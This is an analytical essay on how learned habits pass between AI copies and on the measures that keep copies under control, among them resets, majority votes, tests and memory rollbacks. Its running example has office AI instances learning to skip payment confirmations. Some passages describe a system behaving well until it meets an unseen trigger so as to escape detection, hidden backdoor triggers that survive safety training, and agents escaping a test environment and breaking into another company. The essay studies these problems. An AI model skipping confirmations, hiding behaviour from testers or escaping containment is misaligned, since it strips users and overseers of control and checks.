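Learning can influence selection even when later instances inherit none of it. In what biologists call the Baldwin effect, individuals that learn a useful behaviour survive more often, so selection favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn, and it may eventually become instinctive. A company could produce something similar by trying several different checkpoints and keeping the one whose new instances learn their jobs fastest. If skipping confirmations is part of working fast, the company would be choosing a checkpoint whose instances quickly learn to skip them. This requires differences between checkpoints, so it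 can't happen when every instance comes from the same one.

### How much faster inherited learning could be

The prediction that artificial organisms would pass on acquired traits predates today's AI models. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected people to design the first such organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control, their evolution would have "a Lamarckian component" and be extremely fast. In a working-paper version, Belin and Farmer thought these organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years.

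*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine this claim about speed. Each individual chooses action a or action b. In each generation, the environment rewards the same action for everyone, a with probability p and b otherwise. Individuals that chose the rewarded action have m offspring each, and the others have none. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses a, the lineage's size is therefore multiplied by mf when a is rewarded and by m(1 − f) when b is rewarded.

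Its long-run growth is highest when f equals p. A lineage whose members all chose a would grow fastest for a while, but would die out the first time the environment rewarded b. For any other f, the average loss in logarithmic growth per generation is

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the environment changes so that p is 0.9, but nearly all individuals still have an f of 0.5. R is then about 0.37, so their lineages typically grow about 31% less per generation than one with the best behaviour. Under Darwinian evolution, in which each lineage's behaviour is fixed, the population adapts only as the better lineage takes over. If that lineage starts as one individual in a million, it typically needs about 38 generations to reach half the population. If it starts as one in a billion, it needs about 56, and if nobody has the better behaviour, the population never adapts.

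Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn from the environment and pass on their improvements, so the population no longer depends on a rare lineage that already happened to have the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao find that adaptation is faster still when individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, if they learn effectively enough.

This result assumes that offspring inherit what their parents learned, so it doesn't establish whether AI copies will. It does show why inheritance would matter. Removing all variation stops adaptation in the Darwinian version, but in the Lamarckian version a population that starts out identical can still improve through learning.

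Faster adaptation may not benefit the people who run the system. Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when the test measures the wrong thing. Trying more variants then leads the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its measured performance improves. A company that scores its office instances only on tasks completed would see scores rise as more of them learned to skip confirmations.

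### AI that maintains itself

Those who expect learned traits to spread disagree about who would be in control. Farmer and Belin thought control might pass from people to the artificial organisms. Hendrycks emphasises that competition between companies and between countries could push them to give up control. Müller and colleagues think people could prevent the worst outcomes by keeping complete control over how AI systems replicate.

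Some people are more pessimistic and argue that no one could stay in control of a fully autonomous AI, meaning one that keeps itself running and replaces its own worn-out parts without human help. They accept that a machine can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a reference copy, but no reference copy exists for something the AI has only just learned. To correct a harmful change, a controller would have to detect it, predict its effects and compare them with what the designers wanted. Those effects would depend on other code, the hardware and the outside world.

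Supporters think the parts of such a system would affect the world in more ways than any built-in controller could track. A more intelligent AI could predict more of these effects, but it would also produce more of them. A second controller to correct the first would not help, because the second could go wrong too. Any code or hardware whose effects happened to help it persist would become more common, even if nobody had chosen it.

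The best reply is that the part of the AI that holds its goals doesn't have to change. A fixed core, protected by redundant copies, could control other systems that learn and adapt without being autonomous. Critics add that evolution requires a population whose members can replace one another, so a feedback loop between an AI and its surroundings is not enough. Supporters answer that the AI's own parts are such a population, since they wear out and some designs last or spread better than others.

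The fixed core is a good reason to doubt that drift is inevitable. Supporters also haven't calculated how fast their process would work, so it could be too slow to matter before the Sun destroys the Earth. However, the core would have to recognise when one of the learning systems had gone wrong, and it might need to learn a lot to do that. *AGI and Lock-in* describes the same difficulty in its proposal to start an unchanged AI as a judge whenever an institution faces a hard decision. The judge wouldn't have had a chance to drift beforehand, but somebody would have to explain the case to it, and different summaries of the same facts could lead it to different judgements.

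## The case that those who make the copies decide what is inherited

An instance can pick up bad habits without affecting later instances, as long as nobody copies what it has learned. People who make this argument accept that instances have to learn on the job and that they learn different things, but deny that later instances automatically inherit any of it. Someone first has to fork the instance or write what it learned back into a shared file, and that person can refuse. Under the strictest policy, all copies would come from one protected master version. A company could also pass on useful learning and leave out the rest, if it can tell them apart.

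### Saved states and superorganisms

An early version of this argument is about emulations, software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) assumed that owners could copy emulations as freely as other software and that the copies would then diverge. His January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, covers intelligent programs in general.

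Part of Shulman's proposal was to raise productivity by saving an emulation's state at regular intervals and finding the state in which it worked best, perhaps when it was rested and undistracted. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that state and delete the copy as soon as it finished. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour or so. For a longer job, an emulation would first learn what the job required, and the owner would then save its state again and make copies from there.

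The same method could keep values stable. All copies of a saved state start with the same loyalties, which the owner can examine beforehand through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Their values might later change as their experiences differ, so the owner deletes each copy after a limited time. Shulman imagined a government that staffs its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies and regularly replaces each with a fresh copy of the same state. Such a government could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

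Under this arrangement, later copies inherit almost nothing that earlier copies learned. But Shulman also wanted some learning to carry over. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them all, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. The owner would then control which copies have successors, but not everything those successors inherit. If the best performers also became less honest while being taught, and the test measured only performance, the next generation would be less honest too.

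All of this requires emulations that accept deletion, since one that cared mainly about its own survival would rather escape. Shulman called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He expected competition to favour such groups. People would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of running a copy, and a lineage with even a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid others for hardware.

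The same competition could weaken owners' control over their emulations' values. Shulman worried that owners would feel pressure to adopt changes that made emulations more productive at some risk to the emulations' sanity or values. An owner could refuse to copy such a change, but might go out of business as a result.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson also expects most copies to have short lives. His book *The Age of Em* describes a society run by emulations, or "ems", most of them temporary copies that their makers delete after a short task. He says in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that these "spurs" last only a few hours before they end or retire. Most individuals in such a society would have no descendants, and what they had learned would usually disappear with them.

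Hanson doubts, however, that anyone could easily hold a very large population to one set of values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he suggests that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small, fixed file that any number of copies can share with little effort. It is far from obvious that values separate so neatly from the rest of a large mind. If they don't, parts of a system that adapt to different circumstances may also come to value different things, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of work.

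He also thinks a population of brief copies of one central em would innovate much less. Copies that work on different tasks adapt in different ways, and their minds may be hard to merge afterwards. The owner would have to settle for the em that does best on average, which may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Developers can already merge the weights of some AI models, so this problem may be less severe for AI copies than for emulations.

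Hanson sees less need for shared values, because ems could coordinate through property rights, contracts and trade, as people do, and could agree to the terms of their lives before they were created. He accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensely trained em, and that they would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. His objection is therefore mostly about scale, and gives little reason to doubt that a company could control what 100 office instances pass on, but more reason to doubt that a civilisation could do so for all its copies.

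### How much resets help

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several measures for an institution whose AI systems might drift as they learn. The general idea is to give less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to systems that have hardly changed. The simplest measure is to reset instances often to a state the institution has tested thoroughly.

Suppose that each instance has a 0.1% chance of drifting from its original goals on any given day and never returns to them unless someone resets it. Without a reset, the chance that it has drifted after t days is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which is 0.7% after a week and 31% after a year.

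Resets don't make drift less frequent. Even if the company resets all 1,000 instances every week, roughly one will still drift each day, but it will stay that way for only three or four days on average instead of indefinitely. Weekly resets therefore protect well against slow harm, such as gradually changing a company's priorities, but poorly against an instance that can empty a bank account in an afternoon.

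The calculation for weekly resets assumes that the company returns to the original state, or to a later one that it has checked. If it instead starts each week with copies of whatever was running at the end of the week before, it discards nothing, and a line of instances still has a 31% chance of having drifted after a year.

Assuming a constant daily risk is also a simplification. If the work leads every new instance to start skipping confirmations on its first morning, each reset will remove the habit for only a few hours. Resets work best against changes that are rare or slow to develop.

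Short runs from a known state also make testing easier. An instance that runs for only a week can have only a week's worth of experience, so testers have far fewer possible histories to consider than for one that runs for ten years.

### Supervision, tests and votes

Some jobs take too long for frequent resets. For example, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes letting an AI researcher work on a problem for a long time while copies that spend much less time on it approve each new insight or design. These copies would know less about the subject, so they couldn't tell whether every step was right, but they might still be able to stop anything catastrophic.

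An institution could also inspect learning before spreading it. If a job requires a new skill, engineers could look for the smallest change that gives a trusted system the skill, then test the changed system thoroughly before copying it. If many instances need new information, the institution could show it to a few first and check whether their goals change. This is still write-back, because later instances inherit what earlier ones learned, so it can introduce a harmful change that the inspection missed.

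A tester also has to distinguish drift from a reasonable response to new facts. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving a less informed version of the same system an accurate summary of what the experienced version now wants. If the less informed version is confident that the experienced version has broken a rule that the less informed version never wanted broken, the experienced version has probably drifted. Another method is to give several copies the same arguments in different orders. If their conclusions depend on the order, and they think it shouldn't matter, something other than the evidence is influencing them.

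Neither method settles every case. Experience sometimes gives people good reasons to change their minds, and someone without the experience may not see why. In an unclear case, a very cautious institution could choose a safe but inferior option and keep its systems from encountering the troublesome argument again.

The most direct test is to simulate important situations and see what the system does. But testers can't simulate everything. Years of experience may take too many resources to reproduce, and some inputs are practically impossible to produce. For example, checking whether two prime numbers multiply to give a particular huge number is easy, but finding those primes can be practically impossible. A system could avoid detection by behaving well until it saw them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests extra supervision whenever such an unprecedented input appears, along with tools that let testers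 examine the system's internal computations.

Testers can drift too, because they may have to consider the same information that changed the system they are testing. If only some of them are affected, the others can report the problem, and the institution can then reset both the system and its testers.

A majority vote, which *AGI and Lock-in* recommends against random drift, can cut the risk sharply. Suppose that five instances vote, that each has a 5% chance of having drifted, and that any instance that has drifted votes the wrong way. If they drift independently, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is

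10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. (The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four instances out of five.) But if a single cause makes all five drift together, such as a misleading document that they have all read, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. The vote is then no better than asking one instance.

Even a small shared cause removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of an event that makes all five drift, while the rest of each instance's 5% risk is independent. The majority will then be wrong about 0.6% of the time, five times as often as with fully independent drift. Adding four more voters would nearly eliminate the independent risk but leave the shared 0.5%. The shared risk could be large for instances that come from one checkpoint and do the same job. Giving the voters different backgrounds should reduce it,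 though they would still share the original weights.

*AGI and Lock-in* considers it more likely than not that an institution with all these measures available could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. That judgement is about a future institution with plenty of resources and no serious rivals. A company competing for customers today might not be willing to pay for the same precautions.

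### Domesticated and wild evolution

If someone controls the copying, a population of AIs may resemble farm animals more than wild ones. Boudry and Friederich develop this comparison in reply to Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will make advanced AIs selfish. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that we can infer from this what kind of AI will result.

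The argument relies on a 2009 book in which Godfrey-Smith arranges populations by how closely they resemble textbook cases of Darwinian evolution. His criteria include how accurately individuals reproduce, whether they have separate reproductive cells, whether small genetic changes tend to have small effects on fitness, and whether individuals succeed because of their own characteristics or through luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because some spread faster than others but they don't mutate. Empires are also marginal because they grow at different rates but don't have clear offspring.

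Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be a marginal case of Darwinian evolution in several ways. Developers borrow improvements from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and they can replace a whole design at once instead of adjusting it slightly. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people guide the process. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change before they make it. Their choice of which systems to keep matters even more, because intelligent selection can produce desirable traits even when the variation is random.

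Dogs show that the traits a population evolves depend on who does the selecting. Breeders have favoured meek and obedient animals in many breeds, and dogs that attack humans are often killed or kept from breeding. These breeds evolve under all three of Lewontin's conditions, but away from selfishness. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI systems are still fully domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release.

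Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources could become a grave danger. They borrow the word "feral" to describe such AIs.

Their argument is about whether AIs will become selfish, which is a narrower question than whether a population will drift from its original goals. Whoever controls copying chooses which instances to copy, but may not know what those instances pass on. For example, a manager who forks the fastest office instances controls every act of copying, yet still spreads the habit of skipping confirmations. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for something similar, in which people unintentionally change a breed by favouring certain animals.

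A less Darwinian population can change just as much as a more Darwinian one. Guided changes can be larger and faster than random ones, and traits that members borrow from one another can reach the whole population within a single generation.

### What selection acts on in machine learning

A further argument, from Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), starts from the principle that what a process selects determines what comes to exist. Biological evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to keep itself alive usually leaves no descendants. In machine learning, selection acts on the model's weights, its architecture, the training procedure and the choice of data. Developers keep whatever does well at the tasks they care about, so they are not selecting for the survival of any particular system.

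An organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing to the next generation, but a model that performs badly during training still contributes information, because the training algorithm uses the size and direction of its errors to adjust the weights. Drexler concludes that a drive to survive doesn't arise by default, but allows that a system can acquire something like one in other ways, such as through training on human writing, reinforcement learning or economic pressure on the companies that run it.

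Drexler sees selection for pleasing people as the greater danger. People selected social media algorithms for engagement and got addiction and polarisation too, even though the algorithms have no wish to survive. An office AI might learn to skip confirmations because its users find them annoying, and the users would then be glad to have more copies of it.

His account allows for inherited learning. In what he calls fleet learning, many instances of one system share weight updates based on what all of them have encountered. Knowledge and behaviour then persist even though no individual instance does. As with a shared adapter, all the instances change together, so a harmful lesson in one update spreads to the whole fleet.

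Drexler's claim also fits ordinary model development better than it fits forking. When a company forks its best running instances, it selects whole systems, including their notes and habits.

### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In an April 2026 paper, Müller and colleagues criticise the comparison with domestic animals as too reassuring. Boudry answered first in an essay and then in a short commentary, which *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July with a reply from Müller and colleagues.

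Their main objection is that breeders usually select animals for traits that don't affect control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other animals. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them any harder to control. This shows that skill needn't bring a desire for power. But chess programs only choose moves, so they are weak evidence about systems that can write code and act on the internet.

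A second objection is that many people can make copies. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and other users can all copy and modify it, and no central authority decides what they keep. Müller and colleagues think this resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and breeders, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crops and the many kinds of dog. He adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one dangerous type.

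That is a good answer to the worry that all AIs will become selfish. It is less help to someone who wants copies to keep their original goals. Each hobbyist may decide what their own copies inherit, but nobody decides for the whole population, and breeding in many directions is how dogs came to be so unlike wolves and one another.

Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a model's release. Its developer may prefer obedient systems, but the platforms that use it may keep the versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may keep those that are best at attacking computers. Boudry accepts that this can cause harm, but compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, where the harm comes from people seeking profit rather than from blind evolution. On this view, someone always decides what later copies inherit, but it may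 be someone the original developer would not have trusted to decide.

The next dispute is over whether the people choosing can see what they are choosing. According to Müller and colleagues, AI systems are already skilled at deceiving and keep hidden triggers (inputs that set off behaviour a model otherwise doesn't show) even after ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks such deception is mostly imitation, because models learned from human writing and continue a story in the way it seems to be going. For deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to leave more descendants than honest ones over many generations, but AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving.

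However, the companies can only do this with deception they notice. A fork will inherit a hidden behaviour whether the original was scheming, imitating a character in a novel or responding to an odd pattern in its training.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues add that people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, because they won't understand how the systems work inside. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk. But for thousands of years breeders chose dogs by how they looked and acted, without knowing genetics. The comparison supports his claim that selection by behaviour can produce tame animals. A dog, though, can't work out what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich discuss AI systems that could, and reply that a system would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them.

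Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code, as an example of AI development becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. Both descriptions are partly right. The people running the system decide what counts as success, but the system produces the changes that meet that standard, so they don't decide in detail what the agents inherit.

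One of Boudry's readers brought up more direct evidence about control. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of running instances, but not that OpenAI lost control of copying, which would require the agents to produce later instances that kept what they had learned.

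Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents and expect such agents to be hard to eliminate. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to the overuse of antibiotics, because the agents that survive it will tend to be better at evading it. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. They disagree mainly about how close current AI is to escaping human control over its reproduction.

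Neither side has a way to measure that distance. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeding and ecosystems useful but want regulators to have measurable thresholds for it. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, because a model that can't evolve by itself might evolve as part of a larger system that stores and passes on changes.

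### The price of control

Resetting an instance erases useful learning along with harmful learning. Suppose a new office instance needs two days to learn its suppliers and procedures. If the company resets it every week, it will spend nearly 30% of its time relearning them. Resetting it every 30 days cuts this to about 7%. But at the earlier drift rate of 0.1% a day, the share of instances that have drifted by the end of each period rises from 0.7% to 3%.

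Shulman's method of saving a new state after the learning avoids most of this problem. The company lets one instance learn for two days, saves it and starts all the others from there. That instance has a 0.2% chance of drifting in that time. If it does, every copy starts with the same fault, and a vote among them won't reveal it. But the company has only one state to inspect, so it can test that state much more thoroughly than it could test a thousand separate instances.

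Any such test will find only the kinds of drift it tests for. Imagine 1,000 instances of which 50 have drifted, 45 in ways that the company's test can detect. After the company removes those 45, five of the remaining 955 have drifted, or about 0.5%. The company has removed nine-tenths of the drifted instances, but running the test again won't find the other five. If the company then makes new copies from instances that passed, it may copy one of those five.

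These measures can also prevent changes that people would want. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that the methods that block accidental drift would also block a change of mind after careful reflection. An institution could even preserve an incoherent set of values by preventing progress in philosophy, so that nobody discovered the incoherence. If the values chosen at the beginning were flawed, perfect control over what copies inherit would preserve those flaws.

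Finally, a reset may wrong the instance itself. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets and some of its tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, an institution that relied on these methods might be a moral catastrophe. The methods might not harm a very different kind of mind, and engineers may be able to design systems that they don't harm, but nobody has shown how to tell whether a system is harmed.

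Shulman relied on emulations being willing to be deleted. He pointed out that some people would regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical copy made elsewhere. But the survey question was about a person with a single successor, not one of many copies facing deletion while the others carry on. Shulman also expected people to use psychological techniques to make emulations more willing to sacrifice themselves, and the emulations' consent means less if the people asking for it have trained them to give it.

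## What each kind of copy carries over

The three positions differ first on how much of an instance's experience a new copy receives. This depends on where the instance stores what it learned and which files the owner copies. An owner who claims to have restarted an instance from scratch may have deleted the conversation but kept the instance's notes.

*AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides memory into memory in the weights, working memory in the context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) and external stores. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme that also separates personal memory from system memory, and short-term memory from long-term. For inheritance, it is most useful to order these kinds of memory by permanence, starting with the context, which usually disappears when the session ends.

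### The context and its cached activations

Everything an instance reads or writes during a session enters its context. If an instance that pays invoices reads an email saying that one supplier's bank details never change, it may stop checking them. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the model's current input alone, with its weights unchanged.

As the model reads, it computes intermediate numbers, or activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). It uses some of these numbers to process later tokens, so the machine keeps them in a cache instead of recomputing them. The cache can be much larger than the text. In a model with 60 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 16 bits each, one token takes about 250 kilobytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs about 25 gigabytes, although the text fits in half a megabyte.

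Despite its size, the cache adds nothing to what a copy inherits, because a machine with the same weights and the complete text can recompute it, apart from tiny rounding differences. Copying the cache when forking an instance saves time, but the fork will have learned the same things if only the text is copied.

Even exact forks of a conversation soon diverge. Models usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability, so one fork may ask for confirmation where the other doesn't, even though both started with the same probability of asking.

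*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000, but that a longer window still doesn't store anything between sessions. The compute needed to run the model also grows with the square of the context's length.

An instance can lose part of its context even before the session ends. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can replace the history with a summary, a process called compaction. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), a blog post, warns that the summary may leave out a detail the user still needs. For example, if someone tells an office instance in the morning to ask before paying any new supplier, that instruction could be missing from the summary by the afternoon. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends putting such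 instructions in the project's main instruction file, which the program rereads after compaction.

### Memory stores

A memory store lasts because the instance, or someone else, saves text outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how this works for agents that run on the company's servers. When a session ends, the agent loses everything it has built up that isn't saved in a store. The store is a folder of text documents that the developer attaches when starting a session. The agent receives a short description of the folder and reads and writes the documents with its ordinary file tools.

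A new session can inherit habits from earlier instances through an old memory store, even though, as Anthropic describes, its conversation starts with fresh context. If an earlier instance wrote "approved suppliers don't need confirmation" in the store, the new instance can pick up the habit of skipping confirmation for those suppliers.

An owner who forks an instance that has a store can give the fork its own copy of the notes or have both instances use the same store. Separate copies will drift apart as each instance adds to its own. If the instances share a store, each will also read what the other writes after the fork.

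Backups are easier to get wrong. Suppose an instance has started skipping confirmations since last Tuesday, and the company restores its conversation from that day. The store is outside the conversation, so the restored instance will read today's notes, including the one about approved suppliers, unless the company rolls back the store too. Anthropic saves a version of each document whenever it changes, so the owner can find the old text and write it back. However, Anthropic promises to keep past versions for only 30 days, apart from the recent versions of documents still in the store. If a note changes often and nobody notices the problem for two months, the good version may no longer exist unless somebody exported it.

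A computer can copy notes exactly, but an AI copy that has them won't always behave as they suggest. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, whichever comes first. Further details go in separate files that Claude opens when it needs them, so one instance may read a note that another never opens. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not strictly follow the instructions it does read. On Godfrey-Smith's measure of heritability, the slope could be one for the text of a note but well below one for the behaviour.

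People can read these notes, and Anthropic's log records which session wrote each one, so a memory store is much easier to inspect than a set of weights. But a reviewer can read a note without foreseeing its effects. For example, a reviewer would probably approve "this supplier values quick payment" without expecting it to make an instance skip a check.

Anthropic's stores use a checksum to stop two writers from overwriting each other's work, but it doesn't keep out harmful lessons. A program that wants to change a note can send a checksum of the version it read, and the change fails if someone else has altered the note since then.

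### Skills, instructions and agent code

Agents can save procedures as well as facts. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory research, includes systems that store their failures, workflows and code to do better next time. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) separate the written material an agent reads, such as a description of how to pay an invoice, from the code it runs, such as a program that pays one. They cite Voyager, an agent that writes reusable functions as it explores an open-ended environment, and Gödel Agent, which rewrites the code that decides what it does.

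The difference affects how reliably a habit passes on. An instance that inherits a note about skipping confirmations may still ask now and then. But if one of the ten instances wrote a payment function with no confirmation step, any later instance that calls the function will pay without asking at that point, even if its weights and notes would have led it to ask. For the same reason, Anthropic tells Claude Code users to write a "hook" for anything that must happen every time, such as running a test before each change is added to the code. A hook is a command that the program runs whatever Claude decides to do.

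A checkpoint can't do anything until a program feeds it input and acts on its output, so every new instance has some agent code. To make a true fresh start, the company has to save the original version of this code along with the checkpoint. If it runs the checkpoint inside the latest code instead, the new instance receives every change that earlier instances made to that code.

Where people save a written instruction determines which instances read it. In Claude Code, a personal instruction file affects one user, while a project's file reaches the whole team through version control. An organisation can also install a file that applies to everyone and that individuals can't switch off. If a user asks Claude to add a line to the project's file and the team accepts the change, colleagues' instances will read it at the start of their next sessions. This is write-back through an ordinary software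 process, and it lets people review the lesson before it spreads.

Changes to text and code are also easy to reverse if someone has kept the old version. People can read both, although an expert may need some time to find one missing confirmation step in a long program.

### Adapters

According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a model may not properly understand memories it receives as text, while memories stored in its main weights are hard to update and can conflict with what it already knows. Adapters are a compromise because they change how the model computes without altering the original weights.

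The best-known kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. One of these matrices, W, turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but the adapter needs to store only A and B, which together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. That is 0.8% of the original.

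The saving comes from passing the change through only 16 numbers. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, which the model adds to Wx. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 combinations of the input's numbers. *LoRA* hypothesizes that adapting a model to a new task needs only such simple changes. A higher rank allows more complicated changes, and at full rank an adapter can do roughly what ordinary fine-tuning can.

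Someone has to train an adapter before it can carry anything an instance has learned. In the office example, the company would collect records of the ten instances' work, choose which records to use, and adjust A and B until the model imitated them. Adapting 128 matrices of this size would take about 17 million numbers, or 34 megabytes at 16 bits each.

The adapter stays on disk after the session. A fresh start from the original checkpoint doesn't include it, but a fork of an instance that uses it includes an exact copy if the owner copies the adapter file too. The adapter works properly only with the weights the developers trained it on, because BA is a correction to one particular W. If the company moves to a new base model, it will usually have to train a new adapter.

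A tester can see what the adapter changes by running the model on the same tasks with and without it, although nobody can read a habit directly from the adapter's 17 million numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original behaviour exactly.

That is harder once someone has folded the adapter into the main weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes that the merged model is no slower to run than the original, but its file doesn't show which part of each number came from training the adapter. Computers round their results, so subtracting BA may not give back exactly the same W, and the owner needs to have kept the original file to be sure of recovering it.

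### Fully fine-tuned weights

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight to reduce the model's errors, so one lesson may be spread over millions of weights that each also help with other tasks.

The result is a new checkpoint as big as the old one. A model with 10¹² weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and models of this size are in use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, at 1.04 trillion weights.

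A 25-kilobyte memory file is 80 million times smaller than a 2-terabyte checkpoint. But if two instances use the same checkpoint and agent code, that file may contain everything that distinguishes them once their conversations are over. A company could protect the checkpoint carefully and still forget to check the memory files.

Small changes to the weights can also have large effects. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights, raising its score on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The amount of data that differs between two copies is therefore a poor guide to how differently they'll behave.

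An owner who has kept a model's earlier checkpoint can return to it exactly. Removing one lesson from the weights while keeping everything the model learned afterwards is hard, whereas an owner can remove a lesson from notes by deleting a line. Lin and colleagues describe changes to the weights as irreversible because nobody can roll them back as precisely as text, but this is true only of removing a single lesson.

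A fork has the same weights as its parent, and a restored backup has the weights from the time of the backup. A fresh start has the weights in whichever file the company now treats as its checkpoint. If the company replaces the original with the fine-tuned version, all later fresh starts will have the lesson from fine-tuning, even if they have no notes and an empty context and the company still thinks of them as clean copies.

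### Turning a conversation into notes

A lesson often begins in the context and moves to a more lasting carrier. What later copies receive depends on which parts of the lesson survive the move.

The simplest method is to have a model summarise what happened. In what Anthropic calls dreaming, a model reads an existing memory store and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. It leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and reject the new one.

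Summaries lose detail and can make a lesson more general than it was. If three instances each skip confirmation for one supplier they have good reason to trust, a summary might record that confirmation is usually unnecessary. Later instances could then inherit a rule that none of the three followed.

### Training the effect of a context into the weights

A more elaborate method, context distillation, trains a model to behave as if it could still see text that is no longer in its context. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the basic procedure, in which the same model serves as both a teacher that sees the context and a student that doesn't. The teacher answers questions, and training adjusts the student's weights until its answers are similar to the teacher's.

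Write x for the question, c for the context and y for an answer. The teacher gives an answer with probability p(y | c, x), and the student gives it with probability q(y | x). Training can reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) log[q(y | x)/p(y | c, x)]

Here Σ is a sum over all possible answers. The divergence is zero when student and teacher give every answer the same probability.

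In the office example, c might be a note that confirmations waste time. The model skips confirmation 90% of the time with the note and 10% without it, so the divergence is about 1.76. If training raises the student's rate of skipping to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The company can then delete the note, and new instances will still skip most confirmations.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses this version of the measure. The student writes its own answers, and training compares its probabilities with the teacher's at each token. The student therefore learns from the situations its own answers lead to, rather than from examples the teacher wrote.

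Removing the context while the student learns matters. *P^2O* (2026) compared this kind of training with training that left a helpful prompt in place, and found that the model trained with the prompt came to depend on it and did worse without it. If a company fine-tunes on its instances' work without removing their notes, the new weights might likewise reproduce the habit only when the notes are present.

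What the student absorbs depends on the training questions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) traces context distillation to 2021 and notes that early versions trained one fixed text into the model, such as a persona or a constitution (a written set of principles for it to follow). The paper's own method, meant for new knowledge, splits a document in two and trains a student that sees only the later part to predict that part as well as a teacher that has also read the earlier part does.

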